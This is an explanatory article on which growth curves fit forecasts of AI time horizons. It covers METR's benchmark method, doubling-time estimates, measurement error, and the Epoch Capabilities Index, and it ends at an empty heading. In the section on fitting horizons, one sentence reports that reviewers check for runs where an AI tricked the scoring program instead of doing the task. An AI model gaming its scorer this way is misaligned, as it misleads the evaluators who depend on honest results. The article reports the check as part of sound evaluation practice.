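# Exponential or Logarithmic? Growth Curves in Forecasts of AI on Economically Relevant Tasks

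## What exponential, logarithmic and S-shaped growth mean

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do in paid work combine a measurement of what AI systems can do now with an assumption, usually a growth curve, about how that measurement will change. On an exponential curve, capability multiplies by the same factor every year. On a logarithmic curve, it keeps rising but by less each year, and on an S-shaped curve, it levels off. Two forecasters who agree about today's systems can differ by a factor of several hundred in their forecasts for three years from now, only because they chose different curves.

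The measurement at the center of the debate comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and estimates a *time horizon* for each system: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. (It doesn't mean that the system runs for 12 hours. It usually finishes much sooner.)

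### The curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. If the horizon is h₀ today and the doubling time is d, then after a time t it is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings. With a doubling time of 7 months, a year holds about 1.7 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same pace as annual growth of over 200%. A doubling time of 6 months gives a factor of 4 per year, and one of 3.6 months gives a factor of 10. Because d is in the exponent, a modest error in the doubling time produces a large error in a long forecast.

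In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a forecast of this kind. The longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the longest horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

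Charts of time horizons often have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 101. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 200. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides of the formula shows what happens to an exponential:

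log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The Windows on Theory blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) finds METR's chart remarkable because, although everybody expects newer models to do better, a straight line on a logarithmic axis means that they improve by a steady factor. A line that bends downward on such an axis means slower-than-exponential growth, but the horizon may still gain more hours each year than the year before, as it would if it grew with the square of time.

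Logarithmic growth in time never stops, but it does add less each year. One version is

h(t) = h₀ · (1 + ln(1 + t/τ))

where ln is the natural logarithm and τ sets the pace. With h₀ at 12 hours and τ at 12 months, the horizon gains 8.3 hours in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 3.5 in the third. The curve has no ceiling, but it needs about 1,500 years to reach 100 hours.

An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) does have a ceiling, L:

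h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the inflection point, the time when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The horizon at m is half of L, and the constant k sets the steepness. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k. Forecasters can therefore learn almost nothing about the ceiling L from early data.

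Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 70 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than six years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses this sort of growth under the name *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. AI that speeds up AI research could in principle produce it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that proponents of one such model treat the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down. Genewein and colleagues expect friction in any finite system to bend the curve into an S long before that point. Growth can also move from one type of curve to another.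 In a scenario from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth starts as an exponential at the speed of human researchers, accelerates as AI takes over their work, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally saturates.

### Three claims behind the word "logarithmic"

People who call AI progress logarithmic can mean quite different things, and a good deal of the argument comes from mixing them up.

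*Logarithmic returns* means that each equal gain in capability requires multiplying resources by the same factor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claims in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. In symbols, C = a · log₂ R, where C is capability, R is resources and a is a constant.

That formula does not include time, so a forecast also needs the growth rate of R. If R doubles every r months, then C rises by a/r every month, in a straight line without slowing down. Windows on Theory cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, doubles about every six months. At that rate, logarithmic returns to compute would raise capability by the same amount every six months.

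Whether one equal step every six months is fast or slow depends on what a step is worth. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds one unit of C, and that each unit of C doubles the time horizon. The horizon then doubles every six months. Progress in this example is logarithmic in resources, linear in time on the scale of C, and exponential in time on the scale of hours, all at once and for the same models. Altman's own list pairs the logarithm with a very bullish companion, which Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* quotes: linear increases in intelligence have super-exponential social and economic value. (That one is an assertion about value, and much harder to check.)

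Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times) to get roughly tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They write that this could lead to linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between.

A second claim is that yearly gains will shrink, which is logarithmic growth in time. Logarithmic returns alone don't imply this, because yearly gains also depend on how resources grow. If developers add the same amount of compute each year instead of multiplying it, R grows in a straight line and C follows the logarithmic curve in time. So anyone who infers that yearly gains will shrink because each gain takes more resources must also argue that developers will stop multiplying their compute.

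Others mean that progress is nearing a ceiling. This is a stronger claim, because a logarithmic curve keeps rising and eventually passes any fixed level. Some ceilings come from how a test is scored. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that many AI tests report a percentage, and an exponential fitted to percentages must eventually pass 100%. One such fit stood at 87% in early March 2026 with a doubling time of 237 days, so it would have crossed 100% in late April. This is a fair objection to the fit, but a maximum score on a test is weak evidence that the underlying ability has a maximum.

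### Three years from a 12-hour horizon

The table shows four curves over 36 months, all starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Two of the curves are exponential. One doubles every 7 months, which is METR's long-run trend. The other doubles every 3.6 months, close to the recent pace, which the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts at around 3.5 months. The logarithmic curve is 12 · (1 + ln(1 + t/12)), with t in months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 24 hours, so it starts at its inflection point, and it starts out as fast as the 7-month exponential.

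| Months from start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Logarithmic in time | S-curve, 24-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 1 | 13.2 h | 14.5 h | 13.0 h | 13.2 h |
| 3 | 16.2 h | 21.4 h | 14.7 h | 15.5 h |
| 6 | 21.7 h | 38.1 h | 16.9 h | 18.4 h |
| 12 | 39 h | 121 h | 20 h | 22 h |
| 24 | 129 h | 1,219 h | 25 h | 23.8 h |
| 36 | 424 h | 12,288 h | 29 h | just under 24 h |

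At 40 working hours a week, or 2,000 a year, 424 hours is nearly 11 weeks and 12,288 hours is about six years. The logarithmic curve ends at three and a half working days, and the S-curve can never exceed three. An employer needs a very different plan for a system that can take over a job of a few days than for one that can take over a six-year project.

The projected dates also depend on whether a week means calendar hours or working hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* starts from the same 12 hours and 7-month doubling trend and projects that AI will manage a week-long task in 2028, a month-long task in 2029 and a year-long task in 2031. Those dates fit a 168-hour calendar week. With a 40-hour working week, the same trend reaches a week-long task in early 2027.

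The curves are very hard to tell apart at the start. After one month, the slower exponential, the logarithmic curve and the S-curve are within about a quarter of an hour of each other. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate, and all four curves are still inside it after six months. After a year, only the fast exponential has left it. The same problem arises with real data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) compared METR's exponential with their own model, built from S-curves, and the two gave similar projections until about July 2026.

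The values in the S-curve column depend mostly on the low ceiling. If the ceiling is raised from 24 hours to 10,000 and the starting speed stays about the same, the S-curve reaches a little over 400 hours after 36 months, almost the same as the 7-month exponential. A forecast of S-shaped growth therefore gives almost no information about the next three years unless it specifies the ceiling.

### Paid work and its proxies

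An *economically relevant task* is a piece of work that someone pays for, such as fixing a fault in a shop's payment system, preparing a tax return or drafting a lease. METR's horizons come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the set METR used until spring 2026 had 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Most jobs include many *messy* tasks, where the goal is unclear, context is missing or success can't be checked automatically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, acknowledges in its first sentence that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear."

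How much messiness affects a forecast depends on whether it only delays growth on real work or also slows it. Windows on Theory proposes a "messiness tax": the horizon on real work equals the benchmark horizon times a constant c below 1. Real work then has the same doubling time, d, as the benchmark but lags it by d · log₂(1/c). If c is one eighth and d is 7 months, the lag is three doublings, or 21 months. But if c keeps falling, the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon and the lag keeps growing. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, citing figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI.

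### Who argues for which curve

METR's researchers interpret their data as showing exponential growth, and some policy writers have adopted this view. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the line more than the current point on it. Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, argue for an S-curve. They fitted one to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025, though they offer this as a plausible alternative and not as a rigorous forecast. They conclude that progress is leveling off or possibly linear. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but not necessarily when somebody analyzes it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are among those who argue for faster-than-exponential growth. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,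 they say they think AI is already speeding up AI research, and they expect AI systems able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. A curve that is logarithmic in time is mostly useful as a slow case.

No theory establishes in advance which curve AI progress will follow. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The straight line on METR's chart is therefore a pattern in the results rather than a product of the method, and the method gives no reason to expect it to continue. Ge and colleagues think the pattern held because one technology took over from another. Gains from larger models and more data slowed, and then training models to reason step by step brought a new burst. On their account, the exponential lasts only as long as breakthroughs of that size keep arriving. They grant that breakthroughs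 have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee of the next one.

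## How task time horizons are measured and what the trend shows

Each point on METR's chart summarizes about a thousand AI runs on tasks that people had also attempted while being timed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and described the procedure. METR has since expanded the set of tasks, but the procedure is mostly the same.

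### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Nearly all the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from 1 minute to 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours each. A typical nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues estimate that a task has to take about an hour before it could be a paid project of its own.

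METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, so the early part of the trend depends heavily on tasks a person finishes in half a minute.

To find out how long each task takes, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They got the same instructions as the AI systems and worked as fast as they could. The original paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the calculation leaves out the rest. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable time.

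### From passes and failures to a horizon

To test an AI, METR combines a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. After some tuning on a small practice set, the system attempts every task several times (eight in the original paper, six in METR's current description). Each attempt is counted as a pass or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

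METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures, separately for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks that resemble many others in the suite get less weight, so that a large group of similar tasks can't dominate the result.

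With natural logarithms, the same equation gives the odds of success:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, for example, in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The ratio of the two is 10.7, and setting 4^(1/β) equal to that gives a β of about 0.585. The model's odds of success on a one-hour task are then (289/60)^0.585, or 2.5 to 1, which is a 71% chance.

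OpenAI's GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These give a steeper β of 0.815. The table compares the success rates that the two curves predict.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |
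| 24 hours | 13% | 28% |

Between these two models the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes, so the 80% measure alone would have shown almost no progress. Over the longer run the two have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

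Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 is an artifact of the fitted curve. A LessWrong discussion, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, suggests that a few failures on tasks shorter than a minute may have pulled the 80% horizon down. It also reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about half of the four-to-16-hour ones. The fitted curve, which declines smoothly as tasks get longer, predicts a 57% success rate on a three-hour task.

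METR showed how much the easy tasks matter with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. It changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record was strictly better. The cause is the shape of σ, which predicts near-certain success on trivial tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which also raises the predicted success on very long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

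### From horizons to a doubling time

The release date comes in only at the last step. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log h = a + b · (release date)

The doubling time is (ln 2)/b. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in about six years. The o3 horizon was well above the trend line, which was an early hint that the trend had sped up.

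The intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that measures uncertainty by resampling the data. Each of the 10,000 rounds draws a random set of task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculates everything. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A draw with unusually easy tasks raises the horizon of every model at once, so the line shifts up without getting much steeper. So Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any one model.

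In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which had little effect on the results. It then remeasured 14 models and combined these results with the old values for models from before 2023.

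| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onward | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onward | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The new tasks did not change the estimated doubling time for the whole period, partly because the three oldest models kept their old values. The doubling time for 2023 onward became about a fifth shorter, because the new suite lowered the horizon estimates of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 in the comparison fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that some of the change in the trend reflects this.

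The doubling time depends much more on the starting year than on the choice of task suite. In the newer data, leaving out the first five years cuts it by more than half. That could be a real acceleration, but the most recent trend is also based on the fewest models. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January results, estimates the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also notes that METR based its original suggestion of a 2024 speed-up on only six data points.

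Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away. Models would reach it in February 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196.5 days, in June 2027 if it doubles every 130.8 days, and in January 2027 if it doubles every 88.6 days. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating from the 2025 data, expected models to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which is later than all three of these newer projections.

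### The models outgrow the tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by the end of 2025 it was running out of these for the best models. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the upper end but said it had too few long tasks to rule it out. With the larger suite, the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

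Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. That figure includes a correction METR made in early March 2026, after finding that a mistake in its fitting program made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra, whose interval of 5.3 to 66 hours appeared above, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths over eight hours, and Cotra counts 14 that Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time. With so few long tasks that the model never solves, the suite can show that it is very good but can't measure its ability precisely.

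A few tasks can change the result a lot at this end of the scale. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks that remain in it. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on RE-Bench. METR asked Anthropic whether the model could have seen the answers in training, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization problems.

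The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore weaker evidence of an acceleration than it looks. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes would have grown to about eight hours by the release of Opus 4.6, and eight hours is well within the interval for Opus 4.6.

By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite." No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. By early September, METR had not updated the page again, and its list of recent models without a time horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

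For the strongest models of 2026, the evidence is mostly comparisons with earlier models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It also thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects that last several weeks. In November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks," meaning tasks where a program can check success. Some of the evidence again came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's text. Both assessments are consistent with a continuing exponential, but also with a moderately faster or slower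 one.

METR published a larger update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated lengths far beyond those of the old suite. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, progress is still exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America describes the earlier plot as showing time horizons doubling every four months. That is close to the trend since 2023 and much faster than the seven-month doubling time since 2019.

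The longer tasks address the most urgent problem, which is that a suite with no tasks over 30 hours can't measure a model with a 40-hour time horizon. But long tasks are also the hardest to time.

### How far off the human times could be

Each attempt at a 20-hour task takes 20 hours of a specialist's time and may well fail, so METR has timed very few of its long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, compared with 21 of 169 (12%) in the original paper. Adding long tasks extended the range METR can measure but made the task lengths less certain.

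METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans can be far off. METR compared its estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. For a single human attempt, the factor is about three. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take six.

Some errors in the task lengths don't average out. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, so the horizons of the best models are probably too high. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder test, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

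Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, raises the horizons. A person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish, so leaving that attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found an increase of 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noise is about as large in the opposite direction, so the two effects could roughly cancel, leaving the published horizons nearly right.

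ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if all the human times were too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another. This would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The algebra explains most of this stability. If every human time is off by the same factor c, every horizon is off by c too. Because log(c · h) = log c + log h, the line shifts by log c and its slope b stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if its factor varies with task length.

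METR may have made such an error by giving its harder tasks to its stronger testers. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data. If METR did assign tasks this way, its times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. The newest models then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time is shorter. Kwa and colleagues found what may be a similar distortion when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. They suspect that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are too low, especially for the easier repairs, which would make old models look weaker and the trend look steeper.

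Measured horizons also depend on whose work is timed. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on a small set of real repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents succeeded on these repairs as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held for all of METR's tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the code. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would need another 10 to 18 months to reach 12 hours of that person's work. This gap does not affect the slope of the trend line, but it matters a great deal to an employer who wants to replace an experienced employee.

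### What a horizon does not mean

METR corrects a common misreading of time horizons, which is that they measure how long the AI itself runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer steps and write code more quickly.

According to METR, the 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks the model always solves, tasks it always fails, and tasks it solves only some of the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole data set. All runs ended the same way in 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected from METR's fitted probabilities if the runs were independent. For a business, this means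 that rerunning a failed task often won't help, and that it is worth finding out which tasks the system can do reliably.

The 50% horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model can complete as reliably as many businesses need. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would have to build many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects a 99% horizon to show a similar trend from a lower starting point.

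The steps in METR's long tasks are supposed to depend on one another, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

An AI system with an eight-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a well-specified assignment that would take a new hire a day to do from written instructions. This does not mean that AI can take over every job with an eight-hour day. The tasks used to measure horizons come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve messy tasks and dealing with other people.

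## Why the same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on another

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single estimated score. When ECI scores are plotted against release dates, the best models' scores rise in nearly a straight line. METR's time horizons over the same years, plotted in hours on a linear axis, stay close to zero for a long time and then rise steeply. The two charts cover many of the same models and, for the most part, show the same progress in different units.

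### What a scale can support

On an *interval scale*, equal steps stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Kelvin is a ratio scale, but Celsius puts its zero at the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

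To say that model B is better than model A, we only need to be able to rank them. To say that progress is speeding up, we have to compare the sizes of steps, which requires an interval scale, and to say that capability doubles every seven months, we need a ratio scale. Human working time is a ratio scale of time, since two hours is twice one hour, but that doesn't mean a model with a two-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

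Earthquake magnitudes 5, 6 and 7 are evenly spaced, but each step up represents about 32 times as much energy. A series of earthquakes could likewise grow linearly in magnitude and exponentially in energy, and both descriptions would be correct.

METR's data can show linear or exponential progress, depending on the scale. The simplest way to score a model is by the share of METR's tasks it solves, and each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the 50% horizon. The tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, and are spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the horizon therefore brings about a seventeenth of the tasks, or 6%, within reach. If models gain 6 points every four months, their scores grow linearly while their horizons grow exponentially, doubling roughly every four months.

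For this sort of reason, *How to game the METR plot* suggests that horizons may add little information beyond benchmark accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian provide some support by estimating a single ability number for each AI from its passes and failures. After rescaling, these numbers matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match).

But the choice of axis doesn't fully explain the exponential. METR timed people separately, and those times could have had little to do with which tasks AI systems fail. (Nguyen and Fithian note that METR did find only a weak relationship for video understanding.) The raw score also depends more on the test designer's choices than the time horizon does. If METR had spaced its tasks evenly by the hour, at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 30, the same models would have scored close to zero for years before a sudden rise. Their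 time horizons would have been about the same as now, at least where the suite had tasks short enough to measure them.

### How the ECI works

The ECI doesn't involve human time at all. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks, and since most models have results on only some of them, it compares benchmarks through the models they have in common. According to Epoch AI, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

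score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the same S-shaped function as in METR's calculation, except that METR gets the difficulty of each task from a stopwatch and Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so progress would look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI.

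Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the straight line on the ECI chart is a real pattern in the results, as is the one on METR's logarithmic chart. The ECI's zero and unit size, however, are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used a different convention, under which GPT-5 scored 2.65. A percentage increase in the ECI is therefore meaningless.

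It is less clear whether the ECI is an interval scale. Epoch AI describes it as linear and says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But which jumps count as equal depends on the S-shaped formula, under which raising a score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a function that rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays flat. With that function, the first gain is about one and a half times as large as the second. The two functions fit the data almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data can't be used to determine which gains are equal.

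The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. There's no strong reason to expect this of chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. Without the assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

These problems probably matter more for comparisons between particular models than for the broad trend. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks and refitted their statistical model 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units per year, against 0.55 with every benchmark included. But a single score doesn't capture some specialization. For example, Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests geography from images.

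Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's horizons and found a close relationship (R² = 0.85):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, which gives about 3 hours. A difference of 1.05 units in C therefore corresponds to a 48-fold difference in horizon. When C rises linearly at 0.55 units per year, the formula gives a horizon that grows exponentially, by a factor of 7.6 per year, or a doubling about every four months. On the current ECI scale, one doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points when Epoch AI launched the index.

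### Why harder tasks take people so much longer

One explanation for this exponential is about people rather than AI. Suppose that each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by the same factor. Then

log t = a + b·D

where t is human time, D is difficulty, and a and b are constants. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its capability C, so log h = a + b·C, where h is its horizon. Equal steps in capability then multiply the horizon by equal factors.

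Research on human testing makes this plausible. The times people take on a test question usually follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, and psychologists often model the logarithm of the time as difficulty minus ability. METR's repair tasks fit this pattern. Experienced maintainers finished them 5 to 18 times faster than contractors and were clearly better at the job, but few people would call them 18 times as capable.

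If this is right, how long a task is depends on the kind of worker doing it. The exponential growth would be real, but much of it would reflect how the time humans need increases with difficulty, and AI capability could be improving at a constant rate.

### How small errors add up

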